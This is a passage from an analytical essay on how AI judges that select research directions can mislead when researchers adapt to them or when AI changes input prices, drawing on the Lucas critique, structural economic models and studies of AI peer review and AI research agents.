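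This is a correlation. AI tools may draw scientists towards questions with plenty of data, or scientists already working on those questions may find the tools more useful. Even if AI caused all of the narrowing, the result would describe the combined effect of many developers' tools, not any single laboratory's performative power. A laboratory could also have great performative power without narrowing the field, for example by drawing groups away from a crowded topic into several neglected ones.

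AI-generated citations could shift attention much as position on a list does. If many researchers ask the same assistant for references, the papers it names most often would gain readers, and some of those readers would cite them. The experiments on lists make this plausible, but they involved people reading announcements and don't provide an estimate of the effect of AI assistants.

The effect of a large laboratory's release is hard to estimate because laboratories often release tools for topics that are already growing. In the earlier example, all 40 groups moved because of the release. If 15 of them would have moved anyway, the average shift due to the release would be 25 × 0.30 / 200, or about 0.04, but a simple before-and-after comparison of the field would still give 0.06.

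No one seems to have published an estimate of any laboratory's performative power over a research field. A laboratory could produce one by giving randomly chosen groups early access to a tool and comparing their projects with those of groups still waiting. The developer of an AI research assistant could randomise the order of papers with nearly equal scores, then track what readers cite and work on. Both experiments would miss some of the effect if participants influenced one another. Randomising whole subfields would capture more of it, but there are far fewer subfields than groups, so the estimate would be less precise.

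## The Lucas critique and researchers' response to a new selection rule

When one actor's choices change how a whole field behaves, a model that learned from the field's past behavior can become less reliable, which is the problem raised by the Lucas critique. For example, if a funder replaces its panels with an AI judge that learned from proposals written for human reviewers, researchers may propose different projects, write them up differently and enter different topics.

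### Behaviour that depends on the rule

As Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described the standard practice of his time, economists represented an economy by an equation of the form

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ stands for people's behaviour, such as the share of extra income they spend, rather than a judge's settings as it did earlier. Economists estimated θ from past data, put different future policies into the equation and compared the results. This works only if θ stays the same whichever policy the government chooses.

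Lucas objected that people plan ahead, so their behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do. He proposed two equations instead:

policy = G(current state, λ, chance)

next state = F(current state, policy, θ(λ), chance)

λ describes the government's rule, for instance how much it cuts taxes when unemployment rises. A new λ changes the policies people face, and it also changes θ, because people adjust their plans to the new rule. A model with a fixed θ captures only the first effect. To evaluate a new rule, an economist needs the whole function θ(λ), and data from a single rule provide only one point on it.

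Lucas accepted that the models of his time forecast well a few months ahead. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors, so they could follow slow changes in θ without knowing the cause. But he denied that this success was evidence about the effects of a new rule. Tests of AI judges on later papers have the same limitation.

### Price surprises and temporary tax credits

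In Lucas's version of the Phillips curve, surprise inflation raises output because sellers misread it. A baker who sees the price of bread go up can't tell whether people want more bread or all prices are rising, and baking more is worthwhile only in the first case. If the baker makes the best possible guess from past experience, then

extra output = a × w × (inflation − expected inflation)

w = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of general inflation)

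The number a measures how strongly sellers respond to a better price for their own product. Suppose a is 1, the two variances are equal, and sellers expect 2 per cent inflation. Then w is 0.5, and output is 1 per cent above trend in a year with 4 per cent inflation. As in earlier accounts of the Phillips curve, the gain disappears once sellers expect 4 per cent.

The slope of the relation also depends on policy. If the government's attempts to raise output triple the variance of inflation, w falls to 0.25. The same surprise of 2 percentage points then adds only 0.5 per cent to output, because sellers have learned that a higher price usually means general inflation.

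Another of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that companies expected every change to be permanent. But a temporary credit gives a company more reason to buy now, since equipment will cost more after the credit ends. Lucas compared the two effects on the amount of equipment companies want:

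temporary effect / permanent effect = [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)] / (r + d)

Here r is the cost of capital, d is the rate at which equipment wears out, p is the chance that an existing credit continues next year, and q is the chance that the government introduces one when there is none. With r = 0.14 and d = 0.15, a credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average (p = 0, q = 0.2) has 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. In the extreme case, where the credit comes and goes every year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas assumed that companies adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce these figures somewhat.

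Research funding can also be temporary or permanent. A single call for proposals on proof checking would mostly attract people with a project nearly ready, while a permanent programme might persuade students to train in the subject. A judge that learned from the results of single calls would have little basis for predicting the results of a permanent programme.

### Frisch, Haavelmo, Marschak and Hurwicz

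Lucas wrote that most of his argument was already implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the argument to Ragnar Frisch's 1938 review of an early model by Jan Tinbergen. Frisch called an equation autonomous if it would still hold when other equations in the system changed. He thought Tinbergen had found only relations that held while everything else stayed the same.

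Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the difference in 1944 with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver could measure a very accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and speed, but it would fail as soon as something in the engine changed. Leonid Hurwicz argued in 1962 that an equation is structural only with respect to a particular set of changes. The relation between throttle and speed may still hold when the driver changes but not when the engine does, so its reliability depends on what changes.

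Jacob Marschak recognised in 1953 that a government's decisions could change the structure of the economy. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, he thought this would be rare, and that economists could work out the new structure from new data when it happened. Retraining a judge applies the same remedy. But the new data arrive only after the new rule has been in force for a while, which in research can mean several years of funding the wrong projects.

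### Released code as a sign of sound work

The payoffs in a judge's training record depend on how authors wrote, how reviewers chose and which results other researchers followed up while humans selected research directions. These habits correspond to θ, and the selection rule corresponds to λ.

Suppose 40 of every 100 projects are sound, meaning well designed and carefully carried out. Sound projects succeed half the time and the others succeed 20 per cent of the time. When humans select projects, nobody gets credit for releasing code, and only the teams with sound projects release it, because their code already works. A judge trained on this record correctly learns that a project with released code has a 50 per cent chance of success.

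The laboratory then starts to favour projects with code, and the other teams begin to release theirs too.

| Share of unsound projects that release code | Projects with code, out of 100 | Success rate of projects with code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50% |
| A quarter | 55 | 42% |
| Half | 70 | 37% |
| All | 100 | 32% |

The last figure is the average for all projects, 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%. If the laboratory funds 40 projects with code, the judge predicts 20 successes, but when everyone releases code, the laboratory can expect about 13, the same as if it chose at random. Feedback strength is zero because no project's chance of success depends on its score. The judge fails only because code no longer distinguishes sound teams from the rest.

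Retraining may not solve this for long. When every project has code, code doesn't distinguish sound work from unsound work, so the retrained judge has no basis for rewarding it. If the laboratory stops rewarding code, unsound teams will probably stop making the effort to provide it, and code will again be a sign of sound work. A later version of the judge could relearn the old relation and restart the cycle.

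Whether a feature stays informative depends on how much work it takes to imitate. Suppose a grant is worth 40 weeks of work to a team, and releasing code raises the chance of winning one by 10 percentage points, so that releasing code is worth four weeks of work. A sound team needs one week to tidy its code, while an unsound team needs five weeks to make its code run. Only the sound teams will release code, and the judge's prediction of 50 per cent will hold even though everyone knows the rule. If better coding tools cut the five weeks to two, all the teams will release code and the prediction will fail, even though the selection rule has not changed.

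Rewarding code could still be a good policy. Getting the code to run might reveal errors and so raise the success rate of unsound projects from 20 to 30 per cent. The average for all projects would then be 38 per cent instead of 32. Research would have improved even though the judge's forecast of 50 per cent was wrong.

Something similar has already happened at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which in 2024 tried an AI assistant that checked papers against its list of requirements for authors. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites this trial as a warning, because the assistant improved compliance but authors could pass its checks with invented justifications.

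### Changes too small for people to notice

The most influential reply to Lucas is that governments rarely adopt a new rule. Christopher Sims argued in 1982 that most policy decisions are ordinary moves within a pattern people already know. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed this idea in 2003, calling a policy intervention modest if it is small enough, compared with the usual variation in policy, that people have no reason to think the rule has changed. A model estimated on past data should then predict the intervention's effects fairly well.

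In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, a recent treatment of this reply, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) distinguish between a central bank that surprises people every quarter, while they go on expecting the old rule, and one that announces its plans in advance. They accept that the first approach is sensible for modest changes over a short period. But when they used it to choose US interest rates for eight quarters from the start of 2006, the recommended path needed large surprises several quarters in a row, which they acknowledge makes it less plausible that people would keep being surprised. The second approach requires evidence of how people responded to earlier announcements.

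A funder could create the first situation by using a judge for one round of applications without telling anyone beforehand. The applicants would have written for human reviewers, so the relations in the judge's training data should mostly hold. But the results would be a poor guide to the fifth year of AI selection, because by then applicants would have seen which proposals won.

Human selection is already so inconsistent that a judge's effect might seem small. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS sent papers to two committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. By comparison, a judge that changed one decision in ten would hardly be noticeable.

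Counting changed decisions probably understates the effect on authors, though. An author can't learn much from the outcome when two reviewers disagree for reasons that vary from paper to paper, but a judge that favours the same feature in every round gives all authors the same reason to adopt it. In the code example, once releasing code took only two weeks, a difference of 10 percentage points in the chance of a grant was enough to make every team do it.

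### Tests with few changes of rule

Some of the economists Lucas criticised doubted that his argument explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Goutsmedt and colleagues describe how Lawrence Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein questioned whether changes in people's behaviour had been the cause. Klein also wanted direct evidence of how people form expectations, whereas Lucas assumed that they make the best use of the information they have. A funder could follow Klein by asking applicants what they think its judge rewards.

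The usual statistical test checks whether the estimated behaviour of firms and households changed when the policy rule changed in the past. Lindé objected that this test misses real problems in small samples. Rudebusch thought low statistical power was unlikely to explain his own reassuring result. In 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported that some models with forward-looking behaviour were less stable across changes of policy than older models without it, which was awkward for Lucas's followers.

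Lindé's objection is serious for research. Suppose the success rate of projects with code has fallen from 50 to 32 per cent, and a laboratory has 40 finished projects with code from before the change and 40 from after. A standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect the fall less than 40 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the laboratory would need about 115 projects from each period.

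A relation that has survived past changes can also fail at the next one. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* repeats a 1983 warning that data can refute a relation's stability under changes that have already happened, but its stability under all other changes remains a conjecture. The only large changes in a judge's record may be switches from one human panel to another, which would help little in predicting the effects of a switch to AI.

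The same survey discusses a different way that policy can change an estimated relation. Inflation in recent decades has seemed to respond only weakly to unemployment, which economists call a flat Phillips curve. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that successful policy can produce this pattern. If a central bank offsets every boom before the boom raises inflation, the data will show little connection between the two, even though an unchecked boom would still raise inflation.

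A laboratory could create the same illusion if a project's number of findings equaled 4 + 0.5 × engineers − difficulty and the director added two engineers for each point of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Engineers | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |

A judge that can't observe difficulty would infer from this record that extra engineers add no findings. If the laboratory then cut every team to eight, the hardest project would yield six findings instead of eight. This differs from Lucas's argument because nobody has adapted. The true effect of an engineer is the same as before, but the director's rule had hidden it.

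### What people do when AI evaluates them

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people work differently for an AI evaluator. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, and told about half of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a person would. The criteria were the same for both groups. Workers received a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent under their type of evaluator, so expecting a more lenient evaluator gave them no reason to change their effort.

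Workers who thought ChatGPT would judge their captions wrote longer ones than those who expected human evaluators (an average of 251 characters against 229), but spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94). Among captions of the same length, those written for ChatGPT were worse by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation, whether people or an AI model assessed the quality. The workers writing for ChatGPT were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, but this didn't seem to explain the drop in quality. Captions are very different from research proposals, and the workers had no career at stake, but the experiment is useful because the two groups differed only in who they thought would judge them.

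Job and university applicants also change how they present themselves. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people describe themselves as more analytical when they expect AI to assess them, because they believe that AI values analytical qualities. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, reports that applicants also put less emphasis on creativity and intuition. If researchers also believe that AI values analytical qualities, they may hold back their more speculative ideas from an AI judge, even if it would have rated those ideas highly.

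In both studies, people responded as soon as they knew about the evaluator, before they could learn what it rewarded. Lucas made a similar point against economists who hoped behaviour would change slowly enough for their forecasts to remain useful for a while. He noted that when people know a tax surcharge is temporary, the share of income they spend changes immediately.

Evidence about scientific papers comes mainly from simulations. Hatzel and colleagues had a language model review 984 papers and make only cosmetic edits in response. After ten rounds of this, scores had risen for 36 per cent of papers and fallen for 22 per cent. Much of this was chance, since 27 per cent of scores rose and 28 per cent fell when the model reviewed unchanged papers again. The remaining effect was small overall, but larger for papers that the conference had rejected. The same model reviewed and edited the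 papers, so authors who don't know which model will judge them might gain less.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that AI rewriting raised papers' scores from AI reviewers and made the papers more alike. The similarity could matter more for a judge in the long run, because a judge can't distinguish papers by a feature they all share.

### Visibility, speed and size

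Much human selection already involves AI, often without an official rule change. The machine-learning conference ICLR prohibits reviewers from using AI to generate reviews, yet *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites an analysis that classified more than 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. A 2026 experiment at ICML, another machine-learning conference, randomly assigned reviewers to a ban on AI or to a policy of limited use. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), the policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, and 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI.

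These results are only limited evidence that the move to AI selection is modest, because an AI judge whose scores determine funding would be a much larger change than an AI assistant that reviewers can overrule. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), a study of ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, supports that reading to some extent, since it concludes that AI assistance changes what reviewers write about without directly changing their verdicts. The ICML experiment also can't show what authors would do under a rule that the conference enforced, because many reviewers ignored the two policies it compared.

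Authors can adapt to a judge without knowing its exact criteria, but secrecy makes their response harder to predict. Lucas argued that outsiders can forecast people's responses to a policy only when both understand the policy the same way, and he concluded that governments should explain their policies to citizens. A funder that follows this advice also shows applicants what to imitate. Publishing the criteria is therefore safest when they require things that are hard to fake, such as a result that an independent group has reproduced.

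Researchers can probably adapt to an AI judge faster than to a human panel, because a panel may give an applicant only one decision a year, while an author can have a public model review each draft in an afternoon. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* points out that no rule stops authors from doing this before they submit. It also cites evidence from 2023 that companies revise their financial disclosures once they know machines read them.

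Changing topic takes much longer than changing a draft, because it can require new skills, staff and equipment. None of these experiments followed researchers as they chose what to work on, so the evidence for adaptation is much better for writing than for research directions. A funder that tested a judge openly for one year would mostly see changes in writing. Even if it retrained the judge on that year's results and found its predictions accurate again, researchers might still need several years to finish moving into the topics the judge favours.

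## Reduced-form and structural models of research payoff when AI does the work

A judge's record can go out of date even if nobody changes their behaviour. When AI reduces the resources needed for part of the work, a research direction that used to be a poor choice can become the best one available, while researchers still propose the same projects and describe them in the same way. Whether a judge detects this change depends on what it stores about each direction.

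A reduced-form model describes how observed features and outcomes are related, without modelling the process that produces them. For a research direction, it might include the topic, the methods, and the average return on similar past projects. A structural model describes the process itself, with parameters meant to stay fixed when policy or prices change. It would include how much labour and compute a project needs and what the result is worth, with prices as a separate input.

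Economists also use "reduced-form" more broadly, to include studies that use a careful research design to estimate a causal effect without recovering a full model (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). In that sense, the comparisons of applicants just above and just below a funding line are reduced-form.

### A fall in the price of labour

Suppose direction A needs 20 units of labour and 60 of compute, and its result has an expected value of 96. Direction B needs 90 units of labour and 10 of compute, for an expected value of 110. If each unit costs 1, A returns 96 / 80, or 1.2 per unit of cost, and B returns 110 / 100, or 1.1. AI then cuts the price of labour to a tenth:

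return on A = 96 / (20 × 0.1 + 60) = 96 / 62 ≈ 1.5

return on B = 110 / (90 × 0.1 + 10) = 110 / 19 ≈ 5.8

A judge trained on past returns scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.1, so it keeps choosing A. The laboratory now earns 1.5 on A, which looks like a success, and retraining raises A's score further. B's score stays at 1.1 because nobody works on it. A judge that includes each direction's inputs can recalculate the returns at the new labour price and switch to B. The two directions are level when labour costs about 0.88, so a much smaller fall than tenfold is enough to reverse their order.

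A reduced-form judge could learn something about how prices affect returns if prices had varied in the past. Suppose the laboratory had tried both directions while labour cost between 0.9 and 1.1. A straight line fitted to each direction's returns and extended to a labour price of 0.1 gives about 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B. The ranking is right, but the forecast for B is only about a third of the true figure, because returns rise faster and faster as labour gets cheaper.

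### Which research inputs AI has made cheaper

In reality, AI has lowered the cost of some kinds of labour much more than others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may use it privately. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

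| Output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the study didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. The 30 per cent rise in releases therefore comes from the other two kinds of tool. The number of new apps also rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new apps were poor or users needed longer to find them.

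If developers worked the same hours as before, the labour behind each commit fell by almost two-thirds and the labour behind each release by less than a quarter. An analyst could reasonably use either figure as the fall in the price of programming. B overtakes A in both cases, by 2.6 to 1.4 with the larger fall and 1.4 to 1.3 with the smaller, but only the larger fall would justify reorganising quickly.

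The best evidence on research itself comes from a small experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance of computing time. The submissions' authors then graded the agent's papers.

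The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

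Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. But they tested only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, because their result describes mid-2026 and may not hold for long. At that point, AI had made research engineering much easier, but not the work of judging which experiments are worth running and when to abandon an approach.

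A structural model with only one entry for labour would miss this. Suppose 15 of A's 20 units of labour are engineering and 5 are judgment, and AI cuts only the price of engineering, to a tenth.

| Case | Return on A | Return on B |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| All labour at a tenth of the price | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Only engineering cheaper, B has 60 units of it | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Only engineering cheaper, B has 10 units of it | 1.4 | 1.2 |

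B is the better direction only if more than about 26 of its 90 units are engineering. If it has fewer, the judge that had no information about inputs was right to stay with A, and the structural judge that used a single price for labour would have moved the laboratory to the worse direction.

### When one input holds back the rest

The calculations so far assume that a laboratory can buy as much of every input as it likes. If it can't, cheap labour may add little, because the work waits for something else. Economists often represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on labour L and compute C,

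output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity measures how readily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more labour for each unit of compute. The table starts from one unit of each, which gives an output of 1, and then increases labour alone. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C.)

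| σ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

Demirer and colleagues found their results fit an elasticity of 0.25, the value in the top row. This elasticity measures how well code and other AI output substitutes for the human effort needed at the next stage, such as reviewing changes. It doesn't measure substitution between labour and compute, and it comes from software development, so it may not apply to research.

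Poor substitution affects which direction the laboratory should choose as well as how much it produces. Take the version of B with 60 units of engineering and 30 of judgment. Suppose the laboratory has 300 units of judgment, can't hire more, and has enough money for everything else. It can complete 60 projects like A, worth 5,760, or 10 like B, worth 1,100. If judgment is plentiful but compute is fixed at 300 units, the laboratory can complete 5 projects like A, worth 480, or 30 like B, worth 3,300. A is therefore the better choice when judgment is scarce, and B is better when compute is scarce.

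A judge therefore needs to know which input is scarce, and that can change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, and it separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets each unit of compute do more of the work that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the top row of the table, a tenfold increase in labour gives almost the whole possible gain, so engineering labour beyond that would add nearly nothing, while an AI system that could take over some of the judgment might add a lot. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could hold back research even if AI did all the thinking.

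### How structural models go wrong

A structural model helps only if its structure is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The two are strong substitutes in their baseline model but strong complements, with σ close to zero, in an alternative that allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. With compute held fixed, ten times the labour would raise output more than fourfold if σ were 2, but would add nothing if σ were zero. The same data support both answers, and the data on wages and research compute are limited, so a laboratory that adopted either model would be relying heavily on an assumption.

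Sometimes the unknown parameter σ hardly matters. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* calculates that researchers become about 2.83 times as productive if AI lets them produce eight times as much code, and this figure changes by no more than 3 per cent as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. When coding and other work substitute poorly, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive to yield that much code. But the extra code is also worth less to them, and the two effects nearly cancel. They cancel this closely only when code output rises around eight times, so a laboratory would have to repeat the calculation with its own figures.

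The quantities in a structural model may also change when prices do. Direction A used 20 units of labour and 60 of compute because that was the cheapest method. Suppose engineers could instead spend much longer making the code efficient, so that A took 80 units of labour and 8 of compute. At the old prices this version would have returned 1.09, and nobody would have used it. With labour at a tenth of its price, it returns 96 / 16, or 6.0, compared with 5.8 for B. A judge that assumed A still needed the original quantities would choose B, which has the slightly lower return.

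B's value of 110 could also fall. If AI makes B cheap for one laboratory, it probably makes B cheap for all of them, and many groups may chase the same results. B's value would have to fall below about 29 before the original version of A gave a better return. If B's lead were small, much less crowding could erase it.

### Causal effects in place of a full model

Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that someone choosing a policy often needs to know only certain combinations of a model's parameters, rather than the value of each one. James Heckman later named this idea Marschak's maxim. For example, a funder deciding whether to double a programme needs to know how many more findings the money would bring. If grantees would divide the new money between staff and equipment as they divided the old, the funder doesn't need to know how much each would contribute to the gain.

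Lucas worried about predicting the effects of a change in policy rule. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that, under certain assumptions, an economist can predict these effects from the measured effects of departures from the old rule. The economist needs to have seen enough different departures, including announcements about future policy as well as surprises.

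A hypothetical example shows why announcements matter. A funder has measured how many proof-checking projects start after it offers one unit of money, either without warning this year or announced now for next year.

| Funding | Projects started this year | Projects started next year |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, as a surprise this year | 2 | 0 |
| One unit next year, announced now | 1 | 4 |
| One unit in each year, announced now | 3 | 4 |

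The last row is the sum of the other two. A funder that had seen only surprises would predict two projects in each year. It would miss both the group that starts early because it knows more money is coming and the groups that use the extra year to prepare.

A rule is harder to predict than a fixed plan because it makes policy respond to events. Fujiwara and Pagan work through a small example in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* (2024). A central bank raises its interest rate by 1.1 points for every point of inflation. An oil price shock pushes up inflation for two periods, and an economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had kept the rate unchanged. The table gives the rounded change in each variable.

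| Event | Inflation now | Inflation next period | Interest rate now | Interest rate next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Surprise rise in the rate now | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Rise next period, announced now | −0.22 | −0.48 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Oil shock − 2.19 × surprise − 1.10 × announcement | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The economist looks for amounts of surprise and announcement that together cancel the bank's response in both periods. With two unknown amounts and two interest rates to set to zero, the solution is unique. Adding the same amounts to the inflation columns gives 1.99 and 1.00, exactly what the full model predicts for a constant rate. The economist doesn't need the equations for how firms set prices. Because the economist applies both changes at the start, people in the example already expect the new policy when they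 make their first decisions.

Longer horizons need more kinds of evidence, since each extra period adds another interest rate to match. McKay and Wolf propose using the available shocks to get as close as possible to the new rule. They used two published series of US monetary shocks, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. With these they could closely reproduce every alternative policy they tried except holding the interest rate fixed, or four out of five.

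The method assumes that effects are linear, so that doubling a change doubles its effect. It is therefore unsuitable for changes that permanently move the economy to a new level. It also assumes that people respond only to the current and expected path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate, and not to the rule that produced it. McKay and Wolf point out that this second assumption fails when the policymaker knows things that others don't, because people then also learn from each decision, and how much they learn depends on the rule.

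Research funding often breaks the second assumption. A funder could plausibly use the method to predict the effect of a steadier budget for proof checking, but not the effect of replacing its panels with an AI judge. The money going to each topic might stay the same, but applicants would be writing for a different reader, and other funders might draw different conclusions from an award. The funder couldn't predict these responses from any combination of past budget changes.

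Fujiwara and Pagan accept the theory but doubt that anyone can apply it to ordinary economic data. Their small example has three kinds of shock (oil prices, surprises and announcements) but only two observed series, inflation and the interest rate. An economist can't separate three shocks using two series without already knowing the model, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. McKay and Wolf bring in shock series from outside the model to get around this, but Fujiwara and Pagan think the statistical procedure they then use is unlikely to recover the right responses. They also object that the theory excludes economies in which monetary policy works through channels other than the interest rate.

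A funder is in a better position than an economist studying a central bank from outside, because it knows the date and size of its own surprises and announcements. It still has to separate their effects from everything else that happened in the field, and even then it has to assume something about structure. *When are time series predictions causal?* (Carlson and Shephard, 2026) sets out a general framework for such estimates. One version avoids the Lucas critique by assuming that the functions linking past events to later outcomes stay the same when the policy changes.

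### Black-box and structured models of an economy

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when they build world models, which an AI agent uses to predict the results of its actions before it takes them. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tests how well such models predict when policy changes. The test uses dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which central banks use to study policy by simulating an economy of households and firms that plan ahead.

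Xu simulated an economy under one policy and trained five kinds of predictor on the data. All five predicted the next period accurately under that policy, with errors between about 0.004 and 0.08, scaled by how much the variables normally vary. Xu then raised government spending and made changes in spending last longer. For comparison, Xu trained the same predictors on an equal number of examples that the DSGE model generated under a range of policies and shocks.

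| Predictor | Error under the new policy, trained on the old policy only | Error under the new policy, trained on many policies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Simple neural network | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a network with memory) | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| NextLat (a transformer variant) | 2.39 | 0.28 |

The more flexible networks did worst when they had seen only one policy, and how badly they did depended on how far the new policy moved the economy. In three other economies, conditions stayed close to those in the training data, errors were below 0.3, and broader training barely helped the flexible networks or made them slightly worse. In three more, changes to unemployment benefits, carbon taxes and the cost of starting a firm moved conditions far from the training data, and errors ranged from 3.3 to 18.9. A tenfold fall in the price of labour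 probably belongs with this last group, because the best projects would be ones the laboratory has hardly ever run.

Knowing the structure only roughly didn't help. After very large shocks, a simplified, linear version of the true model had about twice the error of the simple neural network. The structural model was useful because it could generate examples that history didn't contain. A laboratory could do something similar by listing the inputs of its past projects, calculating the projects' returns at hundreds of hypothetical prices, and training its judge on the results.

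Xu's test favours structure in two ways. The policies in the broader training data covered the ones in the test, so the networks didn't have to predict the effects of an unfamiliar policy. The same model also produced the training data and the test, so the simulated economy is correct by definition. If a laboratory's list of inputs were wrong, its judge would learn the mistakes at every price. Xu also acknowledges that the study has no comparison with broad training data from a non-structural source, so the gain may come from variety alone.

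In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent whose decisions stay close to the best possible across a wide enough range of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, an outsider who sees a judge switch from direction A to direction B when labour costs 0.88 learns that the two returns are equal at that price, which gives one equation linking the inputs and values of the two directions. Switches at other prices for labour and compute would give more equations.

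So a judge that always chose well as prices changed would have to contain the equivalent of the input list. Developers wouldn't have to build it in by hand, because a network could learn it from sufficiently varied data. The theorem's main version also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment on which the payoff depends, which isn't true of a judge with strong feedback.

### Which questions need structure

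How much a laboratory needs to know about the process depends on what it expects to change.

| Question about a direction | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| Which of two proposals will do better under this year's rules and prices? | Past features and outcomes |
| What did a grant do for projects near the funding line? | A causal comparison, without a full model |
| What will the direction return if engineering costs a tenth as much? | The inputs it uses, by type, and their prices |
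| Will cheaper engineering raise total output? | The scarce inputs and how well others replace them |
| What would a steady, announced budget do? | The effects of past surprises and announcements, or a model of researchers' plans |
| What will researchers propose once an AI judge selects them? | A model of how they respond to the judge |

The third question is probably the easiest place to add structure, because a laboratory can get most of the information from timesheets and computing logs. The AI judges described earlier learned from titles, abstracts, short pitches and descriptions of methods, which seldom state what the work cost. The list doesn't have to be exact when one direction is far ahead. At a tenth of the old labour price, B would still beat the original version of A even if B needed five times as much compute as the laboratory had estimated. But when only engineering became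 cheaper, B fell behind A once more than about 64 of B's 90 units of labour were judgment. The split between engineering and judgment therefore deserves more care than the exact number of computing hours.

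## Randomised funding as data for learning which research is promising

A laboratory can estimate what a research direction would cost from a list of inputs, but estimating how likely it is to succeed requires the results of past projects. Those results depend on who chose the projects. A funder can remove much of this influence with a partial lottery, which screens proposals for quality and draws the winners at random from those that pass.

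The winners and losers of a fair draw are alike on average in every quality they had before it, including those nobody recorded. The difference between their later results therefore shows the effect of funding across the whole pool, not only for proposals near a funding cutoff. The winners' results also show which features are associated with success when no selector has chosen among the eligible proposals.

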